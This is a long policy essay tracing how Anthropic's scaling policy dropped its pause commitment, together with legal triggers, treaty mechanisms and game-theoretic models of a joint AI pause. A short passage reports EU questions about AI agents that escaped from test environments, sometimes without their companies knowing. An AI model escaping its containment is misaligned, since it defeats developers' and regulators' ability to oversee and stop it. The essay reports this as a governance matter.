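A company that writes its own trigger can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's RSP is a well-documented example, because the company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a log of the changes. Over that period, Anthropic changed its promise to pause into advice for the whole industry.

### The promise of 2023

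In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

One reader objected that "and/or" might let Anthropic delay a release while continuing to train larger models internally. Another replied that the policy had separate conditions for training and for release, so the summary sentence didn't weaken either. The company's announcement, reproduced in the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, supports the stricter reading, since it says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

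In the same announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its current best guess and said it expected to revise them quickly. Its board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. From the first day, then, the policy included a procedure for changing its promise to pause.

It also had a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, in a situation where AI could help to stop it. A competitor that was merely less careful would not have met this description.

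A week later, METR's introduction to the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), suggested a broader exception that was easier to invoke than Anthropic's. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to admit to its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, which would be embarrassing.

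### A wider escape clause

Anthropic broadened its exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes the wider clause in a footnote to the passage on policy changes. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

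In 2023, the exception had required an approaching catastrophe. Now one careless competitor could be enough.

The argument that one company adds little to the risk has a further weakness, because every company can use it at once. If five companies each create an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If one stops, the total falls only to about 7.8 percent, so each company can truthfully claim that stopping would make only a modest difference, even though the five together are responsible for the whole risk.

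OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other.

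Google DeepMind made a looser promise in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company did not say how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

Even with the wider escape clause, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a clear promise to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, managers could first approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also compare new models in training with the one that needed stronger security. If a new model became equally capable,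 Anthropic would "pause training" until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

### Small changes before the large one

Long before it dropped the pause, Anthropic had made several parts of the policy easier to meet and others more demanding.

| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development | Stricter |
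| October 2024 | Lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety buffer | Looser |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Looser |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
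| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | Looser |
| April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Required fully unredacted risk reports to reach at least 200 employees, no longer all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

Counting the companies that have "moved their thresholds" would therefore mean little, because the count could lump together companies that set a new threshold, clarified a definition or abandoned a promise.

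Two of the changes that loosened Anthropic's rules came after the company had trouble following them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushing them, and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement because nobody could yet confidently predict the right size.

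These are sensible reasons, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting such small failures. But if a company changes a rule whenever it finds the rule hard to follow, the rule will end up describing what the company already does.

The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, the company widened the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and any sophisticated insider, meaning roughly someone with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a released model's restrictions. This may be right, but the timing makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or adjusted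 the standard to one it could meet.

### How the pause became a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. By July, the company had revised the text four more times without restoring the old commitment.

The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It rewrote the policy before it ever needed to use the old escape clause.

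The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For a model that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, it will extend those protections to more kinds of use. The much stronger security that would probably be needed against well-resourced attackers is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, "but we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

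A conditional duty to delay remains in an appendix. It applies only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive price or sharply accelerate AI progress. There are two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and release if necessary:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
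- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then at least match their overall reduction in risk.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful or far behind. The reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether others are careful or far behind, and in those cases its promise to delay has no force.

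The second situation may also be rare. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four can is only about 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He argues that a pause was never a central aim of RSPs. He says they were meant to do three things, none of which requires an unbreakable promise: make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about which dangers matter.

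Karnofsky's first argument against a promise to pause alone is that at least some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic would give up its position without persuading them to stop. He thinks these companies don't fit the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same.

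He also thinks the next level of safeguards could not have been achieved without a very long pause. RAND, a research organisation, has described the security needed against the best-equipped states as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. If Anthropic stopped while a model was still in the grey zone, and nothing terrible happened, people might decide that the company had raised a false alarm and pay less attention to its next warning. He accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm could someday be the best choice, but thinks the decision depends too much on the evidence and politics of the moment for a company to commit to it in advance.

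Some critics asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky replies that a last-minute exit would have taught other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. In the meantime, staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one for the old requirements and another for the goals the company thought it could reach.

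The argument about competitors is plausible for a pause of several years, but weaker for a short one. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic obviously lost its place among the leaders because of them. A promise to pause for at most, say, six weeks would have avoided much of the danger Karnofsky describes and given the company time to repair a safeguard, though not to build defences against a hostile state.

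### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence that the old policy worked is the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks. The company's researchers prioritized software that screens for dangerous requests largely because of pressure from the policy. But inventing the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners selling Anthropic's models used the same filters.

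Many of these people had other priorities, and some had different views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal backed by the company's leaders, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and protection would have been weak. He is less sure that this particular goal deserved so much effort.

Anthropic's report to its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard also seems to have helped. When staff later considered weakening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next report. This gave them a reason to be cautious, but they could still make changes they could justify.

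Karnofsky's verdict on security is mixed. The policy helped Anthropic expand its security work, and he considers the limits on how fast data can leave its systems a reasonable bet. But staff disagreed about what they had promised. Some thought they had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic could probably have met without its new limits on data transfer. Even when a threshold is clear, the people who must carry out the response can disagree about what it requires.

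Karnofsky now prefers achievable goals. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

It is much less certain that the threat of a pause produced these results. Karnofsky believes that most of the pressure came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported. If so, Anthropic could drop the pause and lose little. But he is judging what would have happened at one company, and its staff built the filters while the old promise still applied. Some of them may have worked harder because a release depended on the filters.

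By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of the goals in its new safety roadmap by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This is an early test of whether the embarrassment of missing a goal is enough to make the company meet it, but both goals involved starting or writing something. A better test would be a goal that requires the company to reach a certain level of protection at a time when missing it would be tempting.

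### The case against the rewrite

The critics' most basic objection is that a promise is worthless if the person who made it can cancel it at any time. On this view, Anthropic had never told anyone when it would pause. It would pause only if its leaders thought that was a good idea at the time, because otherwise they would change the policy.

Long before the new version, a commenter on the 2023 announcement raised the same objection, warning that Anthropic could end a required pause by revising the policy to weaken the required safeguards. The commenter expected Anthropic to continue without sufficient safeguards, and thought this might even be for the best if its competitors were less responsible, but objected that the company let people believe it would pause.

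Many people believed that Anthropic's policy was binding. One critic reported more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had compared it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. The critic said employees also contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it. Another critic argued that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause, and that dropping it broke a meaningful promise.

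Anthropic encouraged this belief in its documents. In version 2.2, the company called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The condition about competitors appeared in a footnote 13 pages into the main text.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. He points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had written about escape clauses from the start. He also found few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of who had made an important decision because of such a promise. Some people's plans probably depended on the commitment, but the public evidence for this is mostly general claims.

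An earlier defender of the policy replied differently, arguing that the text had made clear when Anthropic would have to pause and that the plan had always been for governments to turn such rules into law. Once that became very unlikely, the defender argued, there was less reason to keep the rules. That may be a fair account of the plan, but most readers of a promise to pause would not have guessed that it depended on legislation.

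Both sides are partly right about whether the commitment was binding. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it, and the company followed its own procedure for changing it. But Anthropic benefited from people's belief in the promise, for instance when they chose to work there because of it, so the company could not fairly treat the policy as a draft once it became hard to keep.

Critics also thought Anthropic was too passive politically. They argued that if competition was forcing it to abandon safeguards it considered necessary, it should tell the public as loudly as it could and call for a pause that covered everyone. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he thinks the new policy will help convey that to regulators. But regulators might just as easily conclude that the companies don't take their own recommendations seriously.

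### A middle position

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They were most worried about the loss of the promise to pause, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a promise would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. The reaction will probably be milder if the company admits to a high risk in a report and then justifies the release.

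They still preferred the new policy, in which Anthropic dropped its promise and explained why, to the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed that would lose it the lead. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the risk even if it was adding a lot. They preferred dropping the promise partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and partly because the escape clause had already made the promise conditional.

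They also saw the new risk reports as an improvement, because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to continue. No other leading company did this in a structured way. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, so the change affected stronger ones that it had not yet built.

Williams and Freund's approval depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond. Many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and some might copy the weaker commitments without the extra reports. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have offered more in place of the pause, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither measure would have required Anthropic to fall behind its competitors.

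Their position is convincing if a pause was never going to happen. If there was even a modest chance that Anthropic would have kept its word, the promise had some value that the reports don't replace. A company could also publish honest reports and keep a narrower promise to pause, with a time limit and safeguards it could realistically finish.

### Making a voluntary trigger harder to rewrite

A company will always need to correct mistakes in its policy. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, without making every change hard. One way to do this is to let a company tighten its rules immediately but make them harder to loosen.

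A *notice* period would stop a company from changing a rule because of a test result it had just received. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before a looser rule took effect, and it released a model about every two months, at least one model would normally have to pass under the old rule. Outsiders would also have time to object. Anthropic has no such waiting period. In 2025, it promised to publish a new version of its rules before any changes took effect, but by July 2026 it could publish changes on the day they took effect.

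*Outside consent* is only partly required. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The Trust must be consulted but can't veto the changes. However, if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors are creating similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The board could remove the need for the Trust's approval by rewriting the policy, since changes require only that the Trust be consulted.

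A veto over looser rules would close that gap if the Trust were willing and able to use it. The commenter who criticised the 2023 announcement noted that the Trust had at one point shrunk to three members, none with technical expertise in AI, and had appointed one director when it could have appointed three. The Trust would need its own technical staff to judge whether a new definition loosened a threshold.

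*Published reasons* are the best-developed of these protections. Anthropic keeps old versions online, publishes marked-up copies of many revisions and describes the changes in a log. But the reasons are sometimes missing, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers covered by version 3.0. Reasons are easier to judge if the company says which current or planned models the change would affect.

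*A penalty for changing the rule* exists only as damage to the company's reputation. The criticism of version 3.0 shows that this damage is real, though it didn't prevent the change. Some of it fell on people who hadn't made the decision, such as employees who had vouched for the policy. No leading AI company is known to have posted a bond of the kind Mengesha suggests. Such a bond would have to cover rewriting a trigger as well as ignoring it, or the company could avoid forfeiting it by changing the rule first.

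Anthropic's other checks mostly concern whether it follows the current policy. Employees can report violations anonymously, the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns, and an outside firm reviews its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. These checks would help expose a broken rule, but they would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause, because the board was entitled to change the policy.

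## Triggers in law and between states

A company's board can't repeal a law, so a trigger written into legislation avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's promise to pause. But the laws that now cover the most capable AI models automate very little. A developer that crosses a legal threshold has to notify someone, run tests or publish documents, but an official still has to decide to stop a model.

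### What the thresholds set off

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. That classifies the model as having "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must then test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

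The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. The model therefore stays in the class unless the developer persuades the Commission to exempt it.

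The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This lets it include models whose developers keep training compute just under the threshold, but only if someone notices the model and decides to act. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve. This could keep the figure from becoming outdated, as the Dow's 250-point threshold did when it became too strict, but Article 51 sets no date for a review.

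California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) use a compute threshold ten times as high. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens of training text to reach it. Both laws apply their strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Threshold | What it sets off | What an official must decide |
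|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations | Notice within two weeks, tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Whether to accept a rebuttal, and whether to restrict the model |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations, plus revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | A published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Whether to sue for a penalty |
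| RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours | Whether to sue for a penalty |

A revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, not whether its model is dangerous, so a small company with a very capable model would avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

Neither state law blocks the release of a model. New York came closest, with a bill its legislature passed in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

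SB 53 gives some legal force to the triggers that companies write for themselves. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, and then follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold for large developers. But the developer may rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid a penalty for ignoring its own promise to pause by deleting the promise first and explaining why.

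### Europe's power to stop a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

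The European Commission's power to stop a model is discretionary. Under *Article 93*, it "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. It can also hold talks with the developer, make the developer's promises legally binding, and then close the matter.

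In an emergency, the European Commission can act faster. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. Danger alone isn't enough, but a developer that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would probably have broken the Act anyway.

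The same regulation solves much of the problem of access for outside evaluators. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can see, including the model's weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data.

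On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and it wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. She adds that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, even if they have a duty to report.

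Virkkunen said investigations were possible. At the end of November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to restrict a model.

### A block without a trigger

The United States acted much faster in June 2026, without any threshold. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the episode in *License to model* (2026). After reports that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid access by foreign nationals. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The government let a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 two weeks later, and on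 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

Ten days before the block, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licence requirement. Anthropic had already given the government an early look at the model, but this did not prevent the block.

This episode weakens the argument that law needs automatic triggers for speed, since an official with a broad power acted in 90 minutes. But no published rule set out what would trigger or end the block, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could predict it or prepare for it. HSF Kramer mentions a legal technology company that sued because its Canadian staff had lost access.

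Anthropic was also fighting the government in court at the time, over a decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The government may have acted purely out of concern about cyberattacks, but this would have been much easier to show if a published trigger had applied equally to every developer.

### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Two days before the block, Anthropic had itself asked for a law that would let the government "block or deter" dangerous releases. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing information is no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

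The detailed version comes from Anthropic (2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

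- A required report or evaluation is missing.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The list doesn't include a halt to training.

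Anthropic presents the enforcement part as a set of options. Under the combination that most restricts the agency, it could not act on its own view of the risk and would have to ask a court for every remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

These limits would make it hard for a government to punish a company it disliked, but they would also make a justified block less likely. Suppose the evaluator recognises a dangerous model 70 percent of the time, the agency then sues 80 percent of the time, and the court agrees in 90 percent of those cases. The law would stop only about half of the dangerous models. The agency also couldn't act on its own evidence, even if that evidence were better than the evaluator's.

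The fourth violation also brings back the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because a frank risk report could lead to a ban. Anthropic suggests penalties for false statements and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assigning highly rated evaluators. Random assignment would help with the pressure on evaluators, but the developer would still write its own report.

### Crisis powers that switch on by themselves

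In the Chatham House think tank's paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid progress on international rules only after an AI crisis. They want governments to draft, in advance, emergency powers that activate automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict AI systems and open channels to other governments. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would discourage misuse.

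In this design, the trigger gives officials a power and lets them decide whether to use it. A false alarm is fairly harmless because they can look at the evidence and do nothing. In a real crisis, they would save time they might otherwise spend arguing about whether they had the authority to act.

The proposal leaves out the hard part, which is specifying the trigger conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of the poor international response to COVID-19 to disputes about where the virus came from and who was to blame. A condition such as "an AI system caused the failure" could lead to the same kind of dispute. It would be quicker to count the hospitals or payment systems that had stopped working and determine the cause later, but a government would then sometimes gain emergency powers over AI because of an ordinary software fault. The powers should also expire on a fixed date,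 or a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

For action between states, the paper recommends that governments draft treaties in advance and keep them ready. An American-led proposal to phase down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, existed years before countries agreed to it in 2016. A finished draft saves time, but Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would depend on political will at the time.

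### Reversing the default

A group of states can rely less on political will by changing what happens when its members fail to agree. The clearest example is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025.

In 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, the UN Security Council would normally have needed a new resolution to punish it. That takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Western governments expected that Russia or China might do so. Resolution 2231 therefore turned the procedure round:

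1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another has failed significantly to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it doesn't pass one, the old sanctions return.

Under this procedure, a veto helps bring sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed the resolution even if it had won more support. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned the next day, 27 September, New York time.

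Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had not properly followed its dispute procedure, so their notice was invalid. The Europeans replied that Iran had been exceeding the limits for years and that they had started the dispute procedure in 2020. Russia and China also held that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on schedule on 18 October 2025.

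The United States had tried the same thing in 2020, two years after it left the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant and so couldn't give notice, and the sanctions didn't return. The text of the rule was the same in both years, but fewer governments accepted in 2020 that the trigger had fired.

Reversing the default therefore kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it couldn't ensure that they would be enforced. A stock exchange can halt trading on its own computers, whereas the UN relies on governments to carry out its sanctions, and two governments consider these sanctions void.

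A harsh response to a breach can also make the next one harder to detect, as it did with Iran. Iran had already restricted inspections after Israeli and American attacks in June 2025. Once the sanctions were back, it said that its September agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors no longer applied.

An AI treaty could use the same device. If one member gave notice of a dangerous capability, all members would have to pause after a short period unless they voted to continue. To discourage false notices, the pause should bind the country that gives notice as well as the country it accuses. This would best deter a country in the lead, which has the most to lose from a pause, but a country that had fallen behind might welcome one.

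The temporary block in Anthropic's proposal has the opposite default, because it ends unless a court acts. If delay and deadlock are likely, the choice of default may matter more than the exact threshold.

### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows when two rivals can rely on a joint pause. Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause their most dangerous AI work. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, in arbitrary units, and the game is symmetric.

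| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The country continues | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both pause. But a country that pauses alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average. Continuing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Pausing is better when 4p > p + 2, which means

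p > 2/3

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither country wants to cheat, but both may go on racing if each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other will stop. A public promise, a phone call, or anything else that makes the rival's pause more believable could be enough to change the result.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the lone racer could gain a lasting advantage. Continuing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country will continue even if it fully trusts the other to pause.

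A penalty can. If a lone racer faces a probability d of detection and a penalty F, racing alone is worth 5 − dF on average. A country that expects its rival to pause will then pause as well if 5 − dF < 4, or

dF > 1

The penalty has to be greater than 2 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and greater than 10 if the chance is 10 percent. A penalty that large exceeds every other payoff in the game.

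This is the minimum for a country that is certain its rival will pause. A less trusting country needs p to exceed 2/(1 + dF). If dF is 2, the required trust is 2/3 again, and if dF is 5, it falls to 1/3. A treaty that barely deters cheating would therefore collapse as soon as either side had doubts.

A rival can impose the penalty without a court by responding to cheating with a return to its own work. The cheat then gains 1 while it is ahead and loses 2 in every later period, because both countries are back to 2 instead of 4. This works well if the game goes on for a long time, but not at all if the cheat can win outright before the rival catches up.

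In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. If racing alone became worth 20 in the game, dF would have to exceed 16. Intentions can also change, because new leaders come to power or power changes the old ones. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more credible if adversaries aren't sure such an advantage is possible, since those adversaries then need less reassurance.

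### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would set that threshold. Work on single-task systems could continue, as could work on more general ones if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 percent a year.

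Like other if-then commitments, the treaty might attract governments that doubt the danger. But the halt would come when the most advanced models were closest to being decisive, which is when racing alone would be worth the most. In the game, the countries would sign when the lone racer's payoff looked like 3 and have to comply when it looked like 5 or 20. The penalties would have to be large enough to deter racing at those higher payoffs.

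The proposal says little about penalties. It correctly argues that powerful members would have an interest in checking on each other, but they would also need the means to do so.

The exemption for safe systems would be very hard to use. Its limit of 0.002 percent a year is more than 5,000 times as strict as the 1 percent a month that AI Futures Project suggested. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 150,000 independent, trouble-free years of operation to show from experience alone that its system met the limit. The developer would instead have to rely on theoretical arguments that nobody yet knows how to make, so the treaty would amount to a ban on general systems once the halt began.

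### Letters and talks

Most of what happened in 2026 could affect p but not dF. A letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, can make support for a slower pace more visible and so make each side a little more willing to believe the other would join in. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a letter provides no way to inspect data centres or punish anyone.

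The talks between the United States and China have a similar limit. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This was more agreement than seemed likely in March, when Wilkinson and colleagues described the two governments' relations on AI as a deadlock. But neither government committed to pause at any threshold, and the announcements included no inspections or penalties.

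The incident channel may be the more useful part. If an AI agent from one country breaks into systems in the other, a quick explanation could prevent the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack. Almost any later trigger would also need the channel, since a country can't warn the other side of a danger without a way to reach it. In November, Uuk reported that Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, so more governments may join the discussion.

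### Hidden training

AI training is harder to check than missile numbers. Arms-control inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can photograph many of their launch sites. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A country could also divide the training among several sites, or improve an existing model with much less compute than its original training used.

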